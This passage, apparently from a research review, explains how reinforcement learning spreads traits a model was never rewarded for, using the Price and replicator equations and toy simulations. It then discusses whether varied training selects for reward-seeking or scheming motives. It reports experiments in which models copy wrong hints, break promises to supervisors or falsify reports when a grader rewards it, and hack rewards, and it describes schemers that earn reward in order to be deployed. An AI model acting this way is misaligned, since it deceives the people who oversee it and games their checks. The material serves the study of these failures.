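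In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied preference training in the language models that give the answers. They tested the models on situations where honesty and kindness conflict. In one, a person has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is given the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing".

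Murthy and colleagues fitted these choices with a formula that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

U is how attractive a reply is to the speaker. Its three terms stand for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The weights ω set how much each aim counts. A speaker who cares only about informing will call a one-star cake terrible, while one who also cares about feelings and appearances may choose "not amazing".

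The experimenters did eight training runs, combining two base models, Llama and Qwen, with two collections of comparisons and two training algorithms. The weights the models gave to each value changed most in the first quarter of training. Comparisons that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on informing, and those that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But with either collection and either algorithm, Qwen still gave more weight to informing and less to appearances than Llama did.

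Each run went through the comparisons only once, so longer training might have narrowed the differences. In half of the runs, the reward came from a reward model built on Llama. If reward models pass on what they inherit, Qwen was learning partly from Llama's leanings in those runs, yet the two models still ended up with different weights.

### When later training erodes a value

Other kinds of training can change a model's expressed values quickly. *Value Drifts* tracked a small Llama model as it learned from example conversations between people and a chatbot. The model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on a different collection of examples barely changed that probability and made the model more supportive of immigration. Both collections were designed to teach models to follow instructions.

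The same paper also tested preference training on invented comparisons in which the two answers took opposite sides. With PPO, the probability of supporting immigration changed by at most 0.02, whichever side the comparisons favoured. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, greatly strengthened a position the model already held but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite position. PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model seems to explain much of the difference, since the model's positions changed more when the experimenters weakened the penalty. An earlier value may therefore last because the learning rule limits how far the model can change, even when the data clearly favour the opposite value.

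The stage at which a model acquires a value may also affect how long the value lasts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was much more robust. The paper describes an attempt to use this difference by teaching a model compassion for animals before its final training.

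*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested whether a model's compassion for animals lasted through further training. The researchers started with a Llama model trained on 3,000 invented texts about animal compassion. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising, and another on 5,000 programming examples. They trained two more copies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A separate language model graded their answers to 30 questions, including one from a farmer who was considering culling wild horses.

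| Further training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness examples | 35.7% |
| Programming examples | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, programming | 30.3% |

The helpfulness examples lowered the score by about two fifths, while the small rise after the programming examples could easily be due to chance. The same order appeared on questions in other languages, although the further training was in English. The training therefore probably changed more than a habit of using certain English phrases.

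Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness examples interfere with compassion because both involve giving people advice and judgements, while programming relies on other parts of the network. They didn't measure this overlap. A simpler possible explanation is that the helpfulness examples made the model worse in general. Its score on control questions fell from 56% to 22%, and 2 of the 20 answers the experimenters inspected were partly gibberish. They also didn't test a third subject, such as mathematics, so it's unclear whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or programming unusually harmless.

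Reinforcement learning lowered compassion even when the subject was programming, so training on programming doesn't preserve compassion under every method. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models. The helpfulness run used an older one, which sided with a mistaken user 63% of the time in tests by Fein and colleagues. The 15-point difference between the runs may therefore come partly from the reward models rather than the subject.

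The compassion study tested a value that came from 3,000 texts added shortly before the final training, whereas the experiment on freedom and love tested leanings that Llama and Gemma showed after pretraining on enormous collections of text. Seawell and colleagues give no score for Llama without the compassion texts, so it isn't clear how much of the original 60.2% those texts added.

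## Traits that grow although the reward does not ask for them

In the experiment by Seawell and colleagues, rewarding a model for programming lowered its compassion for animals, although the reward had nothing to do with animals. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a general account of how such side effects can arise. A *trait* is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity, such as a confident tone, whether or not the reward targets it. *Trait hitchhiking* occurs when an untargeted trait becomes more or less common because training changes the probability of the outputs that contain it.

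Animal breeders, too, have long seen traits appear that they did not select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails also appeared.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect because much of what it does is change how often a model does things it can already do. When an answer is rewarded, the whole answer becomes more likely, including its tone and layout, even if only the final number earned the reward. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards as bounded by what the base model already outputs.

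### The Price equation

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for a model in training, where the model's answers take the place of animals.

Let s be a score for how much of the trait an answer shows, and let T be the average score over all the answers the model might give. A training step changes the probability of each answer, and ω is the new probability divided by the old one. The average of ω over the old answers is 1, because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The score may also change, from s to s + Δs. The change in the average is then

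$$\begin{aligned}\Delta T &= \mathbb{E}[\omega\,(s+\Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s]\\ &= \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]\\ &= \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]\end{aligned}$$

Every average here is over the model's answers before the step. The last line follows because the covariance of ω and s is E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], and E[ω] is 1.

The covariance is called the selection term. It is positive if the answers that became more likely had more of the trait than the others. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within the same answer. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, since a flattering answer is just as flattering after the update. It can matter for traits measured in a network's internal activity, because the network may come to represent the same idea differently.

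Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that a confident tone appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Training then raises the share of correct answers to 60%. If every correct answer gains in the same proportion and every wrong one loses in the same proportion, the shares change like this:

| Kind of answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
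| Confident and correct | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Hesitant and correct | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Confident and wrong | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Hesitant and wrong | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The share of confident answers rises from 40% to 44%, although nobody rewarded confidence. The covariance gives the same increase, since the average of ωs is 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44, and subtracting the original 0.40 leaves 0.04. If training continued until every answer was correct, the share would reach 60% and stop there. If the confident tone had been equally common in right and wrong answers, its share would not have changed.

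Soubki and colleagues checked this behaviour in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and the trait did not affect the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was less common among them.

The equation divides a change that has already occurred into two parts. It can't forecast the change, because nobody knows ω until the update has happened. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls the equation "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law".

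### Models that learned to copy wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues measured hitchhiking in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by training it on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and, except in the control runs, a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward for the correct answer, whether or not that answer agreed with the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each of the six conditions had three seeds, making 18 runs of 100 updates each.

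Sycophancy here means that a wrong hint pulls the model towards the suggested answer. The experimenters tested for it on 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1.

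| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The summed covariances differed from the measured change in sycophancy by less than 0.016 in every condition, averaged over seeds. The two numbers have to agree given enough samples, so the close match suggests that the sampling method works but doesn't test a theory.

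In the table, copying became common only in some of the runs where hints were right more than 25% of the time. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing at random. Copying was never the best strategy, though, even when hints were right 90% of the time. The control models learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the questions correctly without hints, so a model that did the sums could have earned more reward than one that copied.

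Copying is also a less clear-cut case of hitchhiking than the foxes' floppy ears, because copying an accurate hint produces the correct answer, while floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. Soubki and colleagues count copying as hitchhiking because the reward does not depend on agreement with the user. One could equally call it a shortcut that the reward reinforced during training and that gave wrong answers when the hints were wrong.

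Runs within a condition had the same rewards, base model and learning rule, yet some became almost completely sycophantic and others did not. Averaging the three seeds would hide this difference and make the model look moderately sycophantic. Three seeds are also too few to tell whether 90% hints are more dangerous than 50% hints.

### Forecasting a trait from its starting correlation

A second experiment comes closer to predicting which traits will grow. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of separate patterns. Before training, five of the features were more active when the model's answer was correct, five were more active when it was wrong, and five had almost no relation to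 correctness.

The features were measured at one layer, and only the layers after it were trained. The same text therefore always produced the same score, so the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates and three seeds, the first five features generally became more active and the next five less active, while the unrelated ones stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A correlation measured once, before training, thus indicated which direction a feature would move, but not how far.

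The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes an attempt to forecast the size of such changes. Beam is Reflection's first model with publicly available weights. The forecasts use a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model the share of a population that has a given trait. An earlier paper, *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derives replicator equations as a special case of a model of agents that learn from reward.

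Let π be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and let g be the behaviour's advantage under the reward. To calculate g, subtract the average reward of answers without the behaviour from that of answers with it, then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers to one prompt. In the example above, 75% of the confident answers are correct, compared with a third of the others. The gap in average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so g is about 0.83.

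Measured from the group average, answers with the behaviour have an advantage of (1 − π)g and the others have −πg. GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group, strengthens each kind of answer by its advantage times its share. The pushes are therefore π(1 − π)g for the behaviour and the same amount in the opposite direction for everything else. The difference between them gives the growth of the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(π/(1 − π)):

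$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The constant κη is the learning speed of a particular training recipe. A behaviour grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative and stays at its starting level if g is zero.

The biologists' usual version lacks the factor π(1 − π), which greatly affects how fast rare behaviours spread. With this factor and a constant g, a behaviour that starts at 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. Without it, the behaviour takes about twice as long. A rare bad habit may therefore look harmless for much of a training run and then spread quickly.

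Reflection estimated π and g from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning began, and fitted κη on a single completed run. The same reasoning, applied to the reward itself, implies that reward rises in proportion to how much it still varies among answers to the same prompt. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the separate components of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on how well the model could do given several tries at each problem, correlated at 0.46.

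The 0.79 figure covers only what the reward targeted. For misbehaviours, Reflection gives no correlation and reports only that the equation predicted whether each one would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Those predictions were still useful, because the team used them to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and templated answers.

The forecasts also depend on g staying close to its starting value. It often won't, because an advantage measured at the start can disappear as the rest of the model's answers improve. For example, a confident tone has no advantage left once every answer is correct.

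### How a small lead grows

Geodesic Research works on starting points for reinforcement learning whose good traits will last through the rest of training. To illustrate why the starting point might matter so much, Geodesic built a toy model with three possible actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Each action has a strength θ, and a standard formula called softmax turns the strengths into probabilities p. Training changes each strength by

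$$\Delta\theta_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r_i is the reward for the action and r̄ is the current average reward. Suppose the two good actions start at 30% and 20%, with a reward of 1 each, and the bad action starts at 50% with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both good actions are better than average by 0.5. But the first gets a push of 0.15 and the second only 0.10, because the model tries the first more often. The larger push widens its lead, which makes the next push larger still. Geodesic proves that, with very small steps, the ratio between the two keeps rising, and the action that started ahead eventually takes over.

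This changes the confidence example, which assumed that all correct answers gain in the same proportion. If the four kinds of answer are four actions in Geodesic's model, the results are quite different:

| Share of correct answers | Confidence, equal proportions | Confidence, Geodesic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 44% | 46% |
| 90% | 56% | 70% |
| 99% | 60% | 90% |

Both columns use the same reward and starting probabilities, so the learning rule accounts for the whole difference. Under the equal-proportions rule, confidence increases only as much as its original link with correct answers allows. Under Geodesic's rule, confidence also becomes more common among the correct answers, even though it earns no extra reward there, because more of the correct answers were confident than hesitant at the start.

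Geodesic's toy model also qualifies Reflection's claim that a behaviour with no advantage stays at its starting rate. If 60% of both the right and the wrong answers were confident, g would be zero at the start, but confidence would still rise to about 73% by the time 90% of answers were correct. Training strengthens common correct answers more than rare ones and weakens common wrong answers more than rare ones, so it creates a link between confidence and correctness.

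The early lead can arise by chance, because real training estimates each update from a limited sample of answers. Geodesic simulated this with two good actions that started equal. Some runs ended with one action and some with the other, depending on which the model happened to try first. The results varied more with small samples and large steps. This could explain why only some of the models with misleading hints became sycophantic, though nobody has traced those runs back to their first few updates.

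In another simulation, a model could do a task faithfully, which worked 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earned the reward. When both strategies began equally likely, the model learned to cheat. When cheating began rare, the model first learned the faithful strategy but switched to cheating with enough further training. A good starting point therefore delayed the higher-scoring strategy in this simulation but did not prevent it. By the same logic, a long enough run would favour arithmetic over copying hints, but Soubki and colleagues stopped theirs after 100 updates.

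The starting point has a more lasting effect when two motives earn the same reward. Geodesic simulated an "aligned" and a "misaligned" motive, which produced equally good work in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever motive was more common at the start came to dominate, and the training curves looked identical either way. The same problem arose with colour and shape in the red cross example. Geodesic stresses that this does not prove that language models behave the same way. The simulation has a handful of separate actions, whereas a language model's answers share the same weights, so making one answer more likely changes many others.

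### The shares of reward, starting point and learning rule

The simplest learning rule makes the separate contributions visible. Suppose each answer's probability changes by the factor ω = 1 + ηA, where A is how far its reward is above the average and η is the size of the step. For a trait of the text, the Price equation then becomes

$$\Delta T = \eta\,\text{Cov}(A, s)$$

In the confidence example, A is 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. The covariance is 0.1 and η is 0.4, so the rise is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

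The reward enters through A and sets the direction of change. If the designer rewarded wrong answers instead, every sign would flip and confidence would fall. The starting model determines which traits exist and how often each accompanies a good answer. Another model with the same accuracy might be hesitant when it is right, and the same reward would make it more hesitant. The learning rule turns A into ω, either in equal proportions, as here, or in a way that favours common answers, as in Geodesic's model. Clipping can also favour common tokens.

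The contributions mix after the first step, because training changes which traits accompany good answers. The tenth update therefore starts from a model partly shaped by the first nine. The formula also leaves out how an update on one prompt affects answers to others, which is hard to predict. In a forecasting contest that megasilverfist organised and reported in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (2026), entrants predicted how training a model to show more or less of one tendency would change 23 others. The best outside entry had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if its blank answers counted as predictions of no change. The highest score possible given the measurements was about 0.85. The contest used training on examples, without rewards, but reinforcement learning adjusts the same kind of network.

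Evidence from large models is mixed on how much the starting point matters. A team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual examples, then compared them with the finished products, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model scored much the same on moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful requests and cheating on a programming task. For these models, most of the measured safety traits were apparently in place before reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend the finding to other model families, and similar scores can't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning contributed more.

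The result may depend on what the model learned in fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a 2026 study of a model similar to its o4-mini, later training mattered more than earlier training. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' invented documents about AI systems behaving well, a second on 230,000 about systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

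On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored alike, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning, except on a test in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The rewards concerned only mathematics, programming and questions with checkable answers, so good conduct may be another trait that can grow without being rewarded.

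Traits can also vanish without anyone penalising them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning, almost always answered in the script of the user's language. Its developers warn that such a convention can disappear quickly in reinforcement learning if it is not rewarded, even while the model's reasoning improves. By Reflection's equation, a habit that had no effect on reward would not change, so one that disappears was probably lowering the model's reward. For instance, answers in another script may have been correct more often.

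To catch such changes, developers need to know before training which traits accompany reward, and to keep measuring during the run. Soubki and colleagues suggest that when an unwanted trait begins to spread, developers subtract a penalty for it from the reward. This requires someone to think of measuring the trait and to have a reliable score for it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking, the subject of the toy model in *Physics of RL*, is one trait that might spread in this way.

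## Whether varied training teaches models to seek reward itself

Varied training can overcome a maze agent's preference for crosses, but it can't rule out the pursuit of reward itself, because an agent that pursues reward scores well on every task. Each new task may therefore weaken narrower motives and strengthen this one, even if it was rare at first. If so, sufficiently varied training would replace a language model's initial leanings, whatever they were, with the pursuit of reward.

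### How a motive gets itself selected

*Physics of RL* expresses this argument mathematically, starting from the *behavioral selection model*. In this model, a motive is a tendency to favour actions that the AI expects to bring about a particular result. A motive spreads to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants to write correct programs does well but loses points whenever a test is wrong. One that wants to pass tests gains those points but may neglect the reward model's score. One that wants reward pursues every source of points. Training can also strengthen a motive by accident. If an agent wants a high number in the file that records its rewards, and can raise it only by writing good programs, training will strengthen that wish.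 If the agent can edit the file directly, doing so won't strengthen the wish, because the edit doesn't change the reward that training uses.

Three very different kinds of motive could lead an AI to earn the maximum reward in such a setup. The first is a desire for reward itself. The second is a long-term aim that the AI can pursue only if its developers deploy it, so it earns reward in order to be deployed. Researchers call an AI with such an aim a *schemer*. The third is a collection of narrow drives, each suited to some of the tasks.

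Which of these develops also depends on how likely each was beforehand. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 0.1% of a model's behaviour, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1 because it does 10% better than the alternatives. It reaches only 0.26% after 10 rounds, but 93% after 100. The longer training continues, the more the outcome depends on the reward rather than the starting probability.

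In the behavioral selection model, these starting probabilities form an implicit *prior*, which covers everything that makes a motive likely apart from its effect on selection. Pretraining text makes some motives familiar, and developers can make the intended one prominent by describing it in training documents. A network may need fewer weights to store one general motive than hundreds of narrow drives. But narrow drives require less reasoning, while a schemer has to work out each time why earning reward serves its aim. There are also many more possible long-term aims than ways to seek reward, though counting them means little without evidence about which ones networks tend to learn. A schemer that does nothing but earn reward throughout training may also lose its original aim and come to want reward for its own sake.

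The model's author expects the prior to matter even for very capable AI, because training never optimises behaviour completely. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward that would have earned them more, because they never tried. An early penalty can also stop a model from finding a subtler version of the same exploit. Reflection's forecasts combined the same two factors and were more accurate than forecasts from each behaviour's starting share alone, since some behaviours became much more or less common during reinforcement learning.

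Varied training should favour general motives over a collection of narrow ones, because the narrow ones don't cover unfamiliar tasks. If the AI can work out what will score well on such a task, training strengthens whatever motive makes it act on that knowledge. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and one reward model, and a few narrow motives could then be enough for thousands of tasks.

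### A race between two ways of earning reward

*Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at each task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. It assumes that either approach can eventually achieve a perfect score, that each improves faster the more the model uses it, and that practice at one doesn't improve the other. *Physics of RL* describes the last assumption as probably unrealistic.

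A simplified version shows how the race works. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, r its success rate when it does, and q its success rate when it doesn't. With L as the log-odds of p, and time measured so that the learning speed is 1,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = p(1-p)(r-q)$$

This has the same form as Reflection's equation for the spread of a behaviour. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher success rate and the direct approach improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win when both start with the same success rate, if the model gets better at reward-seeking much faster than at the direct approach. Otherwise the direct approach catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and r − q shrinks to zero.

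When a model trains on many tasks, what it learns on one can carry over to others. Suppose that a fraction c of each push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other task, while direct skills don't carry over at all. With N tasks, the push towards reward-seeking on each task is then 1 + c(N − 1) times as strong as it would be with that task alone.

As an example, let reward-seeking succeed 20 percentage points more often than the direct approach for the first 100 units of training on each task, after which the direct approach has caught up. On one task alone, the advantage adds up to 0.2 × 100 = 20. If c is 0.1, the total with N tasks is 20 × (1 + 0.1(N − 1)). Solving the equation gives the total needed to raise reward-seeking from a starting probability p₀ to 50%:

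$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Total push needed | Number of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 1 |
| 1% | 108 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 498 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 5,000 |

When p₀ is small, the first term of the formula is much larger than the others, so a motive with a tenth of the starting probability needs about ten times as many tasks. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore almost a straight line when the starting probability and the number of tasks are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

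The essay reports a nearly straight boundary in its own, more complicated simulations, which gave each task a random starting probability and learning speed and let more similar tasks share more of what the model learned. The boundaries had similar slopes across three different ways of arranging the tasks by similarity. Reward-seeking increased with variety as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The argument depends on these conditions, and nobody has established that they hold for a large language model.

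The table also doesn't account for the total amount of training. Every task gets 100 units, so 5,000 tasks take 5,000 times as much training as one. Suppose instead that the total is fixed at 10,000 units, divided equally among the tasks. Going from 1 task to 100 then raises the total push from 20 to 218, because the model has less time to master each task directly. Going on to 1,000 tasks lowers it slightly, to 202, because the direct approach was already failing to catch up and each task now gets only 10 units. In this example, a motive that starts at 1% can take over, but one that starts at 0.1% can't, however varied the tasks are. So the prior would still decide the outcome when the motive starts out too rare for the amount of training available.

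Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind a trait. They use it to predict that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. The framework can correctly account for changes in a trait without showing how large the effect of variety is in a commercial training run. The size of that effect depends on how rare the reward-seeking motive is at first and how well it transfers.

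### What o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

A model that aims to please its users and one that seeks reward behave the same way whenever the reward favours what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs change its behaviour.

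They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, style guides and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred longer for-loops. A second copy of the same checkpoint learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

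$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{others want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{others want } f)$$

R is how often the model's code shows feature f. If 70% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's used comprehensions, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the documents had to give two parties conflicting wishes. In early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was also unreliable, because some models suspected a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

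The experiment covered three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, a control that should matter little to a programmer. Testing each feature with all six pairs of parties, in two directions per pair, required 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint. The later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average over 14 coding tests. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any party the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on the other two.

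Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
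| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents hadn't made it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced similar results.

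To check the method, the experimenters trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. The method usually identified the party each copy had been trained to please. But the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four main tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training may have been too weak to reverse this. A change in the gap between checkpoints is therefore more informative than a single gap in the grader's favour.

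The method also found larger gaps in models trained for *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned to hack less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15 after the training.

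The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. They don't show that the variety of tasks caused the increase, because the later checkpoints had more training and no comparison run used the same amount of training on fewer tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the released version of o3.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same kind of experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or its rewards may have left less to gain from thinking about the grader. It may also have absorbed the documents less well. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem, as their models rarely recalled the documents in some tests.

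### Why variety might not be enough

The scaling argument works only if updates carry over between tasks. A model that learns to think about the grader in programming may not do so when it gives medical advice, just as a person may care about marks in school but not in a hobby. If c were 0 in the example above, training on 5,000 tasks would produce no more push on each task than training on that task alone. Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking can depend on context, and limit most of their claims to programming.

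A model might also never represent reward as a goal, as Turner argued for reinforcement learning in general. *Physics of RL* accepts this possibility even for infinitely long training, since a model could in principle memorise the right action for every task. There is evidence, however, that recent models do represent reward and that this affects their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 came to distinguish internally between tasks whose rewards were easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A model can use such a representation without wanting reward for its own sake, but these findings counter the claim that thoughts about reward are too rare for training to strengthen.

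Thinking about the grader may also take extra computation without any benefit. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that a model needs direct skill at a task anyway, so an extra layer of reasoning about reward would add little. Another reader noted that arithmetic generalises well across tasks even though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favours whatever is general, including the motive of doing what the user asked.

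After fine-tuning, following instructions is presumably much more common than reasoning about reward. If both earn the same reward on every task, r − q is zero, so under the equation training doesn't favour reward-seeking, however many tasks there are. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that the more common of two equally rewarded motives tends to extend its lead. Reward-seeking can overtake following instructions only where the reward favours something the user didn't ask for, as when a faulty test rejects a correct program. If that happened in 1% of tasks, and reward-seeking earned full reward there while following instructions earned none, the average advantage would be 0.01, a twentieth of the advantage in the example. Unlike that advantage, it wouldn't shrink as the model became more skilled. It would last until someone corrected the faulty tests, so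 even a small share of flawed rewards could matter over a long training run.

### Telling similar motives apart

Even if a general motive takes over, it need not be reward-seeking. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds this motive plausible should also find several similar ones plausible, and that these carry different risks. For example, a model might want to keep its influence on how future versions behave. In ordinary training it would earn the same reward as a reward-seeker, since it would lose that influence if it earned less.

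To separate these two motives, developers could make a credible offer of high reward for obviously bad behaviour, on the understanding that they will then try to train the behaviour away. A reward-seeker should accept, whereas a model that wants lasting influence should decline. Combined with the experiment on beliefs about the grader, this gives different predictions for the main candidates:

| Main motive | When the grader and users want different things | When developers offer reward for bad behaviour |
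|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Lasting influence | Follows the grader if this protects its influence | Declines |
| A long-term aim (schemer) | Follows the grader while this helps its aim | Usually declines |
| A patchwork of narrow drives | Mostly keeps its habits | Depends on how familiar the situation is |
| Doing what users want | Follows users | Declines |

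The second and third rows look almost the same. They should differ when the model can serve its aim by giving up influence, for instance by making a deal with its developers that ends its deployment. A schemer might accept the deal, while a model that wanted influence for its own sake would not. A model that wants to please users might also decline only because it recognised a test, so a single response can't show which motive a model has. The grader gap can't separate reward-seekers from schemers either, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking whenever a grader is present.

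An increase in the grader gap could also reflect greater skill rather than a stronger motive. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) stresses the difference between training that changes a model's motives and training that changes its actions. A later checkpoint might care no more about reward than an earlier one but be better at working out what a grader rewards. The invented documents reduce this problem by stating the grader's preference, but the model still has to recall the preference and recognise that it applies. Asking both checkpoints, midway through the same task, what the grader rewards would show how much of the gap comes from recall.

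Testing the effect of variety requires controlled training runs, which *Physics of RL* outlines. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward measurably helps, then fine-tune copies of a language model to do this reasoning at different starting rates. They would train some copies on single tasks and others on larger sets, and measure how far the effects of training carry over to tasks outside the training set. If the scaling law holds, reward-seeking should take over from lower starting rates as the sets grow. Every copy would need the same number of training steps to separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

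## Narrow training that changes a language model's conduct broadly

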